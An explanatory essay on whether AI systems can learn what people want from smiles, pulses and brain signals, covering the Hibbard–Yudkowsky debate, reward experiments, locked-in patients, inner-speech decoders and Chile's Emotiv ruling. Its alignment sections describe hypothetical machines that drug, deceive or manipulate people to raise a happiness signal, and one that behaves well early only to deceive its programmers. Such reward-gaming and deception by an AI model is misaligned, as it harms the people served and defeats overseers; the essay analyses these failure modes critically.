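Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as the designer would wish. Any computer can tell that two pictures differ by comparing their pixels, but whether both count as a "smile" depends on where the category ends, and a set of examples doesn't settle that. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he imagines a machine trained on three pictures of smiles and several pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car. "Smiling humans" fits all the examples, but so does a category that includes molecular smileys, because none appeared in the training data as a counterexample.

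A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. No realistic training set could rule out more than a tiny fraction of these. What the machine learns therefore depends heavily on its inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story he admits may not be true. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, and it did perfectly on new photographs from the same collection but no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if trained on the same examples.

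The designers could add molecular smileys to the training data as negative examples, but only if they thought of them. Yudkowsky is right in principle that there would always be more cases they had missed. How much this matters in practice depends on how well learning systems generalise, and they have generalised better than he suggests in his essay. He uses chess as a warning, doubting that a neural network could learn to generate winning moves from examples of winning and losing ones. The strongest chess programs now rely on neural networks that learned to evaluate positions, though they also search ahead.

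### Rewarding agreement

By then Hibbard had changed his design. His first response to the draft chapter quotes his 2004 paper, which replaced fixed recognition with two learning processes that run together. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness the first process detects. People could then keep correcting the machine as the world changed.

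Yudkowsky replied that the same problem remained, since the machine might now count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard answered that people rely on shared classifications all the time, that hardly anyone would call a molecular smiley a human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this too. He had already repudiated permanently fixed recognition, and he now wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article, though he saw no chance of that.

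The new design has a weakness of the kind Yudkowsky described. If the first process mistook something else for a person, that thing's "agreement" would help decide what happiness is and who is human.

Human consensus also doesn't cover every case. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose case raised the question of whether ending her life support would be murder. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine the answer, because nobody then had faced the question. A very powerful machine would create many more situations that nobody has thought about. Hibbard could fairly reply that continual learning is meant for such situations, since people could judge each new case as it arose. That would work only if the machine waited for their judgement before acting and could not influence it.

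### When the smile is real

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that even if Hibbard's machine recognised smiles perfectly, it would behave well while it was weak because pleasing people would be its only way to make them smile. Once it was powerful, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. One commenter on the essay suggested that the machine might behave well early on mainly to deceive its programmers, since the smiles it got by pleasing them would be trivial compared with what it could produce later.

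The wired faces and the molecular smileys are different failures. A machine that counts a molecular smiley has misidentified happiness, which a perfect sensor would prevent. A machine that drugs someone into euphoria may have identified the person's happiness correctly but produced it by means the person would reject, and a perfect sensor would not prevent that.

Drugs are the crudest way to make people smile, but a machine could also deceive them. It might falsely tell a woman that her estranged brother has forgiven her, and her joy would be genuine while she believed it. Or it could change what people want. A man who hopes to write a novel might gradually come to want only the short comic videos the machine shows him, and a perfect sensor would then correctly detect that he was content. By then he might even endorse the change, though it would have appalled him a year earlier. So even if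 a sensor could measure endorsement, the designers would still have to decide whether his earlier or later view should count.

In the 2003 exchange, Hibbard answered the charge about drugs by arguing that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world that linked happiness to family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness to loneliness and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, whose simple liking for milk and warmth grows into a rich love for its mother. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him most, but that he would never think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

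The example also counts against Hibbard's argument, because he would refuse the recording out of care for his wife, and a machine rewarded only for the sound would have no such reason. His analogy assumes that a simple reward will lead to concern for the person who provides it. This may happen in babies, but they also inherit much more from evolution than a liking for milk.

Another member of the mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, suggested in 2006 that a machine built to Hibbard's revised design would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that the machine should value long-term life satisfaction, and that most people wouldn't consider someone under permanent stimulation to be satisfied with life in this sense. Powell objected that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would care only about what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that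 people express their emotions partly through what they say and the whole way they live.

If the machine could learn that standard, it would have a reason to leave the pleasure centres alone. But a camera can detect a smile in a fraction of a second, if imperfectly, whereas judging someone's life satisfaction requires a view of what a good life is for that person. Relying less on bodily signals therefore makes the proposal safer but harder to build.

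The same revision would also have the machine count people who had died as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed these safeguards as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". They fix a fault, which Hibbard had identified in 2001, in how the machine adds up happiness, but they do not affect how the machine produces happiness.

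### Knowing what people meant

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, also objected to such scenarios in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). His example is a machine whose goal is to make people happy, and which plans to put everyone on a dopamine drip even though they beg it to stop. A superintelligent machine would understand that its designers never intended this, and that the plan contradicted nearly everything it knew about happiness. Loosemore argued that a machine able to ignore such a glaring contradiction would make similar mistakes elsewhere, and so would never have become superintelligent.

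Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Singularity Institute's successor, had answered an earlier version of this argument in his essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). A machine can understand what people intend without being motivated to do it. A call-centre worker paid only by the number of calls he finishes may know that his employer wants customers to get help, and still hang up on the difficult ones. His beliefs don't contradict each other, because his employer can want one thing and pay him for another. The machine's knowledge that people object to the drip would likewise affect its plans only if its goals gave it a reason to care about the objection, or if the people objecting could stop it.

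Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) includes a version of the smiley-face scenario that makes the same point using Hume's law, the principle that facts alone don't determine what one ought to do. Greater intelligence gives a machine more facts and better plans, but does not by itself change its goals.

Loosemore's argument is stronger if the machine's goal is to do what its designers meant, because it would then treat their protests as evidence that it had made a mistake. Hibbard's machine has no such goal, so someone would have to build it in. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Bensinger accepts that it may make no sense to imagine a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values. But he worries that the first AI able to design more capable successors might lack that understanding, and that the goals might already be fixed by the time a successor acquired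 it.

This part of the case has weakened. Current language models can easily explain why people would not want their faces wired into smiles, and developers can still retrain them. Developers can therefore try to use that understanding in training, which neither side could count on in 2006. Making the system act on what it understands is still a separate task. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky said the real problem was communicating a category such as "good" to a machine, so better understanding helps with the problem as he described it then, though not with Bensinger's version.

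In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) recommends that an AI learn and inherit human values in detail, as a starting point for further reflection. He and Hibbard agreed that a machine would have to learn what people value, but disagreed about whether it could do so through reinforcement based on expressions of happiness.

### Three ways to spend an evening

An invented example shows how a signal can fail even if the sensor is perfect. A home assistant chooses one action each evening for a man who lives alone, and its reward is the number of minutes he spends smiling over the next three hours. The last column shows how he would rate the action if someone fully explained it to him beforehand, from −10 (strongly reject) to +10 (strongly endorse).

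| Action | Minutes smiling | His rating |
|---|---|---|
| Play a comedy | 15 | +3 |
| Invite a friend over | 30 | +8 |
| Put a euphoric drug in his tea | 170 | −10 |

While the assistant can choose only between the comedy and the friend, ranking the actions by smiles matches the man's own ranking. A developer could test the assistant for a thousand evenings and never see it make the wrong choice. If it then becomes able to order and serve the drug, it will do so, even though that is the action he endorses least. The sensor is still accurate, since he really does smile for 170 minutes.

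The developer might try adding his rating to the reward, with each point worth w minutes. The friend then scores 30 + 8w and the drug scores 170 − 10w, so the friend scores higher only if w is greater than 140/18, or about 7.8. Even then, the assistant must get the rating before he drinks the tea. If it asks him while he is euphoric and he answers +10, the drug scores 170 + 10w, which is higher than the friend's score whatever the weight.

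More generally, one can think of any bodily signal as a sum:

signal = effect of what the person endorses + effect of everything else

In ordinary life, the second part may be small or vary at random, and then the signal is a useful guide. A system that selects actions for a high signal will favour those that make either part large. This does little harm unless an available action can make the second part very large, as the drug does here. Almost all of the highest signal may then come from something the person never wanted. Economists call a related problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

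The danger therefore depends on both what the system can do and how well it measures. The computer that timed people's decisions by their gaze could control only when a question ended, and its effect on their answers was small. A system that could also choose the options, the information and the surroundings would have far more ways to raise the signal it is rewarded for.

### Smiles and pulses in experiments

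Researchers have used bodily responses as rewards in small experiments, with none of these dramatic results. In *Learning via Social Awareness* (2018), Natasha Jaques and colleagues recorded the facial expressions of a small group of people looking at sketches by Sketch-RNN, a neural network that produces simple line drawings. A second system learned which of Sketch-RNN's internal codes led to drawings that people reacted to positively, then shifted new codes in that direction.

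The adjusted sketches produced significantly more positive expressions than the original ones, and people also rated them more highly. Because the ratings are a second measure, they suggest that the system had made better drawings and had not just found a trick for making people smile. Jaques and colleagues also suggested that awareness of social feedback could contribute to AI safety, but their experiment could not test this, because a program that can only draw sketches cannot drug or deceive its viewers. It resembles the home assistant before the drug became available.

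In *Visceral Machines* (2019), Daniel McDuff, who led the webcam study of advertisements, and Ashish Kapoor measured the pulses of people driving a car in a simulator. When the body prepares for danger, small blood vessels constrict and the pulse measured at the finger weakens. McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict this response from the driver's view of the road, then used its predictions as an additional reward for an AI learning to drive in the simulator. The AI learned faster and had fewer collisions during training.

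The result makes sense because collisions are rare, so an AI that learns only from them gets little guidance. A predicted fear response gives it a signal as it approaches a wall. But the experiment took place entirely in simulation, and nobody's pulse responded to the AI's own driving. The signal also measured the drivers' alarm, not what they wanted. A parked car would presumably alarm nobody, so a reward for calm has to be combined with a reward for getting somewhere, as McDuff and Kapoor did.

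### Brain responses predicted without a scan

Once trained, the network in the driving study replaced the pulse sensor, and some models can now do something similar for brain scans. In 2025, researchers at Meta introduced TRIBE, which predicts fMRI responses to a video from its images, sound and dialogue. They trained it on scans of four people who each watched many hours of television and films. It won that year's Algonauts competition, in which teams predicted the same people's responses to films not used in training. Its predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.21 with the recorded activity, partly because the scans are noisy.

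That result is about prediction. To optimise content, a developer would generate many versions of a video, keep the one with the highest predicted response, and perhaps repeat the process. The model's errors matter more when it is used this way, because the version selected may be one whose effect the model has overestimated. Only scans of people watching that version could show whether it produces the predicted response.

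Greta Tuckute and colleagues ran this kind of check with text in *Driving and Suppressing the Human Language Network Using Large Language Models* (2024). They scanned five people reading 1,000 sentences and trained a model to predict how the brain's language areas would respond. They used the model to find new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses, then scanned other people reading them. The predictions held up in these new readers, so a model can help choose content that affects the brain as predicted.

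The response depended largely on how surprising and well formed a sentence was, and strange sentences tended to produce stronger responses than ordinary ones. A writing assistant that optimised for this signal would therefore write stranger prose, whether or not its readers wanted it.

TRIBE is similarly limited as a tool for finding out what viewers want. The 2025 version predicts activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so it does not cover the nucleus accumbens, where activity forecast crowdfunding results. A company could still optimise a video for strong responses in areas that process faces, speech or movement, but a frightening video might produce those responses as easily as one people were glad to have watched.

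## Patients who cannot speak

Some people with severe brain injuries can't speak, nod or blink on request. For a few of them, a brain recording has been the only way to answer a question.

### Tennis for yes, home for no

*Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), by Adrian Owen and colleagues, describes a 23-year-old woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state after a traffic accident. Patients in this state have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. Five months after the accident, the researchers scanned her with fMRI while asking her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through her home. The tennis instruction activated her supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, and the home instruction activated areas that deal with places. The same areas become active when healthy people imagine these things.

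Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered this activity automatically, without awareness. In *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007), Owen's team cited further data and argued that awareness was still the simplest explanation. The woman's activity also lasted about half a minute at a time, until she was told to rest, and that is long for a reflex response to a word.

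Researchers then used the two tasks as a code. Martin Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested 54 patients, of whom five produced the expected brain activity on command. One of the five was a young man with whom doctors had found no way to communicate at the bedside. The researchers asked him six questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine tennis for yes and walking through his home for no. He answered five questions correctly, and the scan for the sixth showed no clear response. The cue to respond was always the word "answer", so the cue could not have triggered thoughts of tennis.

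*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) combined data on 353 patients at six centres. Trained staff first checked at the bedside whether each patient responded to spoken commands. The patients then had fMRI, EEG or both while being given instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand".

| Bedside diagnosis | Patients | Followed commands on fMRI or EEG |
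|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, with response to commands or intelligible speech | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

The first two rows contain the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside. Sixty of them (25%) responded to commands on fMRI or EEG. *Can she hear me?* (2026) applies "up to one in four" to patients diagnosed as vegetative, but that figure also includes people who showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among patients whom doctors had classed as unconscious, the figure was one in five.

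Even these percentages are not estimates for all such patients. The chronically ill patients had survived their injuries and reached a specialist centre, and the share who responded ranged from 2% to 45% across centres. Agreement between fMRI and EEG was barely better than chance, which is a problem if both are meant to detect the same ability. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may fluctuate between tests, or that the two methods detect somewhat different things.

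False alarms probably can't explain most of the result. If none of the 241 patients had been aware and each method had wrongly flagged 5% of them, about 16 would have appeared to respond, though giving patients several tasks could have raised that number.

### When the scan shows nothing

A failure to respond is much weaker evidence than a response. Of the 112 patients in the last two rows of the table, 69 (62%) showed no response on fMRI or EEG, although they had followed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside. In *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following* (2017), the tennis task worked for nine of ten healthy people but for none of the three patients who could follow commands at the bedside.

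The patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep imagining for minutes at a time. Someone may be aware but deaf, asleep, confused or too tired to continue. The centres also set strict thresholds to avoid mistaking noise for a response, which makes a real response easier to miss.

Suppose 40% of the patients in a ward are aware, and the test detects 38% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the unaware patients. A response would raise the probability that a patient is aware from 40% to about 84%, but no response would lower it only to about 30%. A doctor who took a negative result as proof that a patient was unaware would therefore be wrong about roughly three in ten of the patients who did not respond.

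Following a command is also easier than answering a question. To answer, the patient has to understand the question, decide on an answer, remember which task stands for it, and perform that task. Osborne, Owen and Fernández-Espejo (2015) report in *The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness* that most patients who can follow commands in a scanner cannot use their responses to communicate. The 60 patients in the 2024 study had followed commands, which does not show that they could state their wishes.

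### A signal used as speech

Imagining tennis means "yes" only because the researcher proposed the code and the patient chose to use it. It therefore differs from a smile at an advertisement or a rise in skin conductance, even though a machine records all three.

An observer who relies on an involuntary signal has to make every inference from the recording to what the person endorses. When a patient uses brain activity to answer a question, the observer still has to identify that activity correctly, but doesn't have to infer whether the patient endorses the answer. The researchers chose the two tasks because they activate different brain areas, which makes them fairly easy for the machine to tell apart.

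A patient can therefore use a deliberate signal to express endorsement of a desire. A doctor could ask him whether he wants a stronger painkiller, and then whether he would still want it if it left him too drowsy to follow his family's conversation. A patient like Frankfurt's unwilling addict could answer yes to "Do you crave a cigarette?" and no to "Do you want us to give you one?" A recording of his response to a picture of cigarettes would show at most the craving.

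A patient who answers questions through a brain scanner could still lie, or agree with the doctor to be polite, as he could in any self-report. But he can also correct a misunderstanding if someone asks the right follow-up question, which he could not do if others were only interpreting his pulse.

*Improving Diagnosis and Prognosis in Acute Severe Brain Injury*, a protocol for testing patients in intensive care, does not treat brain responses to sounds and touch as evidence of awareness, because they can occur without any cooperation from the patient. It tests for awareness by asking patients to imagine something on command. The EEG system that rewrote image prompts relied on involuntary reactions, and its developers tested it only on healthy people.

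### People without language

Many people with profound intellectual disabilities, and some with advanced dementia, cannot learn a code like this. Carers still have to decide what to feed them and judge whether they are in pain or enjoying an outing. When someone cannot answer deliberately, involuntary signals might be the best evidence available.

Skin conductance has given unclear results. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Attune & Stimulate‐Checklist* (2026) tested a checklist that observers use to record the emotional state of people with severe or profound intellectual disabilities in daily life. It found support for the checklist's reliability and validity in research, but no clear link between the arousal that observers recorded and skin conductance. The observers may have had trouble telling under-arousal from calm, a question the study leaves for future research. Skin conductance may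 also have changed for reasons unrelated to emotion.

In the pain study *Specific Behavioral Responses Rather Than Autonomic Responses*, facial movements tracked the strength of a painful stimulus more closely than heart rate did. Among people with intellectual disabilities, the correlation with stimulus strength was 0.41 for facial movements, the same as in the comparison group. It was −0.05 for heart rate and 0.23 for skin conductance, and the latter was not statistically significant.

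A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation, so facial coding could help carers notice pain but would often give the wrong severity. The participants' ratings on a pyramid-shaped scale had a higher correlation, 0.57, which is encouraging for people who can use such a scale. But because the study tested facial coding on people who could give ratings, the result may not hold for those with more severe disabilities.

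Carers who know someone well may notice signs that standard coding systems omit. In *Physiological and Emotional Responses of Disabled Children to Therapeutic Clowns*, a pilot study, nurses were confident they could read the responses of children who had no reliable way to express themselves, and several said they could "definitely" tell what a movement meant. The study's conventional measures did not support their interpretations. The nurses may still have been right, because those measures included interviews and cards with faces on them, which the children could not use.

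One could test such confidence by filming a child during several activities, showing the film without sound to two nurses separately, and asking each which activity the child was enjoying. If the nurses agreed, and the child later reached for that activity when offered a choice, their reading would have some independent support. Agreement alone would not be enough, since both nurses might have learned the same mistaken rule.

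The whole field lacks an independent standard against which to check carers' judgements. *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility as a Descriptor* (2026), a review of research on people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities, found that every study relied on proxies, usually carers or relatives, to judge quality of life. Researchers also disagreed about what bodily measures meant. Some used them as signs of emotional wellbeing, while others treated them as separate from quality of life, having found that blood oxygen improved after a treatment but the quality-of-life score did not. A decoder trained on carers' judgements might alert a new carer to something an experienced one would notice, but it could not show whether the experienced carer was right.

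These people can still express preferences through behaviour. A woman who turns away from orange juice every morning and drinks apple juice shows a preference more clearly than a sensor could. If she learns that people remove a cup when she pushes it away, she may start to push it away on purpose, as a simple form of communication. Carers can encourage this by offering real choices and responding consistently. Some people may never form views about their own desires, and they would then have no endorsement of those desires for a sensor to detect. Their comfort and distress still matter, and a carer doesn't need evidence of endorsement to treat pain.

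Advanced dementia raises a further difficulty because the person could once say what they wanted. Suppose a man was a vegetarian for fifty years on moral grounds and now smiles whenever he eats a sausage. The smile is fairly good evidence that he likes the taste. Whether his carers should keep serving sausages depends on how much weight his earlier commitment should have now that he no longer remembers it. Measuring his enjoyment more accurately would not help them decide.

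### Whether a yes is enough

The hardest use of the method for patients who can answer in a scanner would be a decision about their own treatment. Doctors normally require a patient to have the capacity to make the decision. In England and Wales, for example, the Mental Capacity Act requires that the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. The young man in Monti's study showed that he could communicate and that he remembered facts about his life, but giving his father's name did not require him to weigh information.

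*Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces* (2014) questions what "communicate" means in such cases, and even for locked-in patients, who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. This may be too pessimistic about locked-in patients, since paralysis alone doesn't impair judgement. But the doubt is a serious concern for patients with brain injuries, who may understand a short question without being able to compare two treatments.

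The error rate also matters. Five correct answers out of six is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. If the true accuracy is 85% and errors are independent, the majority answer would be right about 94% of the time when the same question is asked three times, and about 97% of the time when it is asked five times. But a patient who misheard the question or has forgotten which task means yes may give the same wrong answer every time.

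A careful team could guard against this by including questions with known answers, repeating important questions on different days, and reversing the wording. Someone who answers yes to both "Do you want the treatment to continue?" and "Do you want the treatment to stop?" has not made a usable choice. The team would also need to give him a way to say that he doesn't know or hasn't understood, which a yes-or-no code doesn't allow.

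The certainty needed depends on what is at stake. One apparent yes to "Are you in pain?" is a good reason to try a painkiller, because being wrong does little harm, but one apparent yes to withdrawing life support would not be nearly enough to act on. Even after many consistent answers, the patient would have responded only to the options other people thought to offer, and he might have preferred one that nobody mentioned.

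### Communication in complete paralysis

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Patients who are locked in can usually still move their eyes, and many communicate with an eye tracker. Some later become completely locked in and lose their eye movements too, although their minds may remain clear.

In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues at the University of Tübingen reported in *PLOS Biology* that four completely locked-in patients could answer yes-or-no questions through fNIRS recordings of blood flow in the brain. The researchers wrote that patients had repeatedly given positive answers about their quality of life. If this was right, it mattered greatly to people with ALS deciding whether to accept a ventilator.

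Spüler, who worked at the same university, challenged the result in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). After a whistleblower raised concerns, the university and the German Research Foundation investigated. According to Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, the university's commission found selective use of data, missing data, undisclosed data and scripts, and possible corruption of data through incorrect analysis. The journal withdrew the paper in December 2019. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2019), both investigations found the researchers at fault in how they collected, handled and analysed data, but did not comment on the underlying method. The researchers stood by their work and said they would challenge the findings in court.

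The retraction removes the evidence that these four completely locked-in patients communicated, including their reported answers about quality of life. Nobody could have checked those answers against a known fact, so their value depended entirely on the decoder's accuracy. The retraction doesn't show that completely locked-in patients are unable to communicate.

*Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* (2018) followed three people with late-stage ALS for 27 months. They controlled a system through their brains' responses to flickering green and blue lights, with a median accuracy of 83.3%. One became completely locked in during the study but continued to use the system accurately and answered yes-or-no questions with it.

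Chaudhary and others later tried electrodes inside the brain. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (2022) describes a man with ALS who learned to raise or lower the firing of neurons in his motor cortex by listening to a tone that changed with it. He used this to select letters one at a time and spelled out phrases about his needs and experiences. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (2024) explains that he had to select each letter twice, once to identify it and once to confirm it. If each step were independently correct 80% of the time, about 94% of the confirmed letters would be correct.

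Spelling is slower than answering yes or no, but random letters hardly ever make a sensible sentence, so the message itself is evidence that the system is working. Spelling also lets the patient raise a subject that nobody has asked about. Still, the evidence comes from only one man, and some of the researchers had also worked on the retracted paper, so replication by an independent team would be particularly valuable.

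### Decoding inner speech

Some newer implants let people with paralysis communicate much faster by decoding their attempts to speak. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, a man with ALS used one with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 97.5% accuracy. But trying to speak with weak muscles is tiring, so *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, *Cell*, 2025) tested whether people could imagine the words instead.

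Four people with electrodes in the motor cortex took part, three with ALS and one who had had a stroke. Three of them imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned their brain activity into text. With a 50-word vocabulary, their word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words, were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of the three also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates from 26% to 54%. Even the lowest error rate would leave a mistake in most sentences of normal length. All three preferred imagining words because it took less effort.

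None of the four participants was completely locked in. The most severely paralysed could still move his eyes, and the researchers tested him only on single words. His brain activity nevertheless differed between imagining a word and trying to say it.

Imagined speech produced patterns in the motor cortex similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore pick up some imagined speech. Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech they had not asked for. One woman memorised sequences of three arrows before moving a joystick. A decoder using signals from an area involved in speech could identify the directions she was remembering, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. It could not do this when there was only one arrow, or when she had to remember a line drawing that required similar movements.

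Two other participants silently counted coloured shapes in a grid. The decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted, although the software processed each number separately and was not programmed to favour ascending order.

More open-ended thoughts were much harder to decode. When the researchers asked the same two people to think about something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced an average of 22 words for one and 9 for the other. It still produced about 6 and 5 when they were asked to clear their minds. Most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, and the researchers chose not to publish it because they could not tell whether it reflected what the participants were thinking. The software contains a language model that favours likely word sequences, so a plausible phrase may come partly from the model, and treating it as a confession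 would be a serious risk.

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards, one of which is for implants that decode attempted speech. They trained the decoder on both attempted and imagined speech, but labelled all the imagined sentences as silence. The decoder then ignored imagined speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before. They tested this only on recorded data, so it still needs a trial in live use.

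One study used a password for implants that decode imagined speech. The system displayed nothing unless the user first imagined saying "chittychittybangbang", a keyword chosen because it is phonetically complex and people rarely say it. The system responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials with one participant, half with the keyword and half without. The keyword lets the user deliberately mark which inner speech is meant for other people.

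The test was easier than daily life would be. The 40 trials without the keyword are too few to rule out a false unlocking rate of several per cent. A person may have thousands of verbal thoughts in a day, and at a rate of 1%, 2,000 of them would unlock the system by accident 20 times. The researchers also set the keyword's probability in the language model at 50% per sentence, matching its frequency in the test, whereas a product would have to use a far lower probability.

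The keyword also controls only what the system outputs. To detect the keyword, the decoder has to keep processing the user's inner speech even while it is locked. A company or hacker with access to the recordings could run another decoder on them without the lock, so users would need limits on who can collect and keep the data. Some laws on neural data now try to set these limits.

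## The Chilean ruling on brain data and the laws on bodily signals

Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, agreed to let a company record his brain activity and then went to court over what it did with the recordings. The Chilean Supreme Court ruled in his favour on 9 August 2023. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, call it the world's first judgment on data from neurotechnology.

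### Girardi against Emotiv

Girardi bought an EEG headset called Insight from the website of Emotiv, a company in San Francisco, and received it in March 2022. To use it, he opened an account on Emotiv's cloud and accepted the company's terms, then installed its software and accepted them again. He decided not to pay for the "PRO" licence, which users needed to export their recordings, and used the free one. He recorded his brain activity and learned that Emotiv had stored all the recordings on its cloud.

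He told the courts that hackers could steal the recordings, that someone could trace them back to him, and that companies could sell them or use them for purposes he had not agreed to. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after users closed their accounts. He asked the courts to order the company to delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users, and stop selling the headset in Chile until it had done so.

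Girardi was an unusual customer because he had helped initiate a 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution that requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Emotiv accused him of misusing the legal action and said he had listed only hypothetical risks. It pointed out that he had expressly consented and could have withdrawn his consent, but had never asked to. It also said the data it kept for research were fully anonymous, so they counted as statistics and fell outside Chile's data-protection law.

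The Court rejected this last argument. Chile has a separate law on research with human subjects, which requires people's prior, express, free and informed consent, and generally requires researchers to ask again if the terms of the research change. The Court held that Emotiv needed this consent before it could use the data for research, even if it anonymized the data. A customer's acceptance of the company's terms was not enough, because the company had to ask for this consent specifically and state the purpose of the research.

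However, the Court found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's privacy and his physical and psychological integrity because the company had sold the headset without every necessary authorisation and before the health authority had evaluated it. The health authority had reported that the headset didn't need its authorisation, and the missing document was a customs certificate. The Court still reasoned that officials should examine a technology that records brain activity before anyone sells it.

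The Court granted only part of what Girardi had asked for. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from his use of the headset, and it ordered the health and customs authorities to review the product. It did not stop sales or order a new privacy policy. Girardi's lawyer said the ruling would not bar Emotiv from all business in Chile, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

The health authority's review did not settle much either. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that the authority concluded in 2024 that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. The headset was therefore outside the authority's ordinary powers. A bill to turn the constitutional amendment into detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still before the Chamber of Deputies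 in April 2026.

The same analysis notes that Insight's software also produces performance scores and detects facial expressions. The deletion order covers all information stored from Girardi's use of the device, presumably including any scores in his account. But the Court did not decide which scores a company may calculate, or what should happen to a model already trained on someone's recordings.

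### Why agreeing to a recording may not be enough

The Court's reasoning was about research, but the same problem can arise when a company uses a recording to learn what a customer wants. The general argument runs as follows:

1. A person validly consents to disclosing something only if they know what they will disclose and can withhold it.
2. Bodily reactions are largely involuntary, so a person wearing a sensor can't choose which reactions to disclose.
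3. What others can infer from a recording grows after the person has made it.
4. So when people agree to a recording, they can neither know nor withhold everything it will disclose.
5. So consent to a recording is not consent to every inference that someone might draw from it.

The first premise is too strong if taken literally. A patient can validly consent to a blood test without knowing or controlling what her blood will show, but she must know what the doctor is testing for. If the laboratory also ran a pregnancy test and sent the result to her employer, it would have gone beyond her consent. So the premise should require only that people know what kinds of things others will look for. The conclusion still follows, because someone who agrees to a recording today can't know what kinds of things others will look for in it in ten years.

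The second premise allows that people can take the sensor off. A woman with a smartwatch can withhold all her pulse data, but she can't easily share how her pulse responds to exercise while hiding how it responds when a certain colleague joins the call. In conversation, she could answer one question and refuse another. The difference is one of degree, since her voice and face also reveal things she didn't mean to share. Some devices can give people more control, as the keyword lock for inner speech did, but people can't choose which of their heartbeats are meant to communicate something.

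The third premise requires only that nobody can tell in advance how much a recording will reveal. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues compare brain data with tissue samples. Hospitals collected many of these when nobody could identify a donor without a name on the label, and genetic testing has since made that possible. Similarly, in the research on inner speech, a decoder trained on brain recordings of attempted speech could also pick up some imagined speech. Companies may still never be able to read everything, because most of the decoders described so far were poor at judging individuals, and a better model can't recover information that the sensor never captured.

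Many inferences will also be wrong. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) warns that rules based on consent may be inadequate for systems that make probabilistic guesses about mental states, which people may not understand or control. If the woman's pulse rises when her colleague joins, software might infer that she is attracted to him when she actually dreads talking to him. A company would then have a record of an attraction she doesn't feel. The right to see and correct inferences would help her more than a better consent form.

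Consent can also fail because a person isn't free to refuse. An employee may agree to wear a sensor because she fears for her job. The EU Court of Justice recognised a similar pressure when it barred sexual "tests" of asylum seekers even if they volunteered.

### What safeguards can repair

A company could accept this argument and still design a product that people can validly agree to use. Suppose it sells an assistant for people who work at a computer. A webcam records the user's face and gaze, and a smartwatch measures her heart rate, but no sensor records her brain activity. The software infers what she wants, such as a break, a different song, or the blue jacket in an online shop instead of the grey one.

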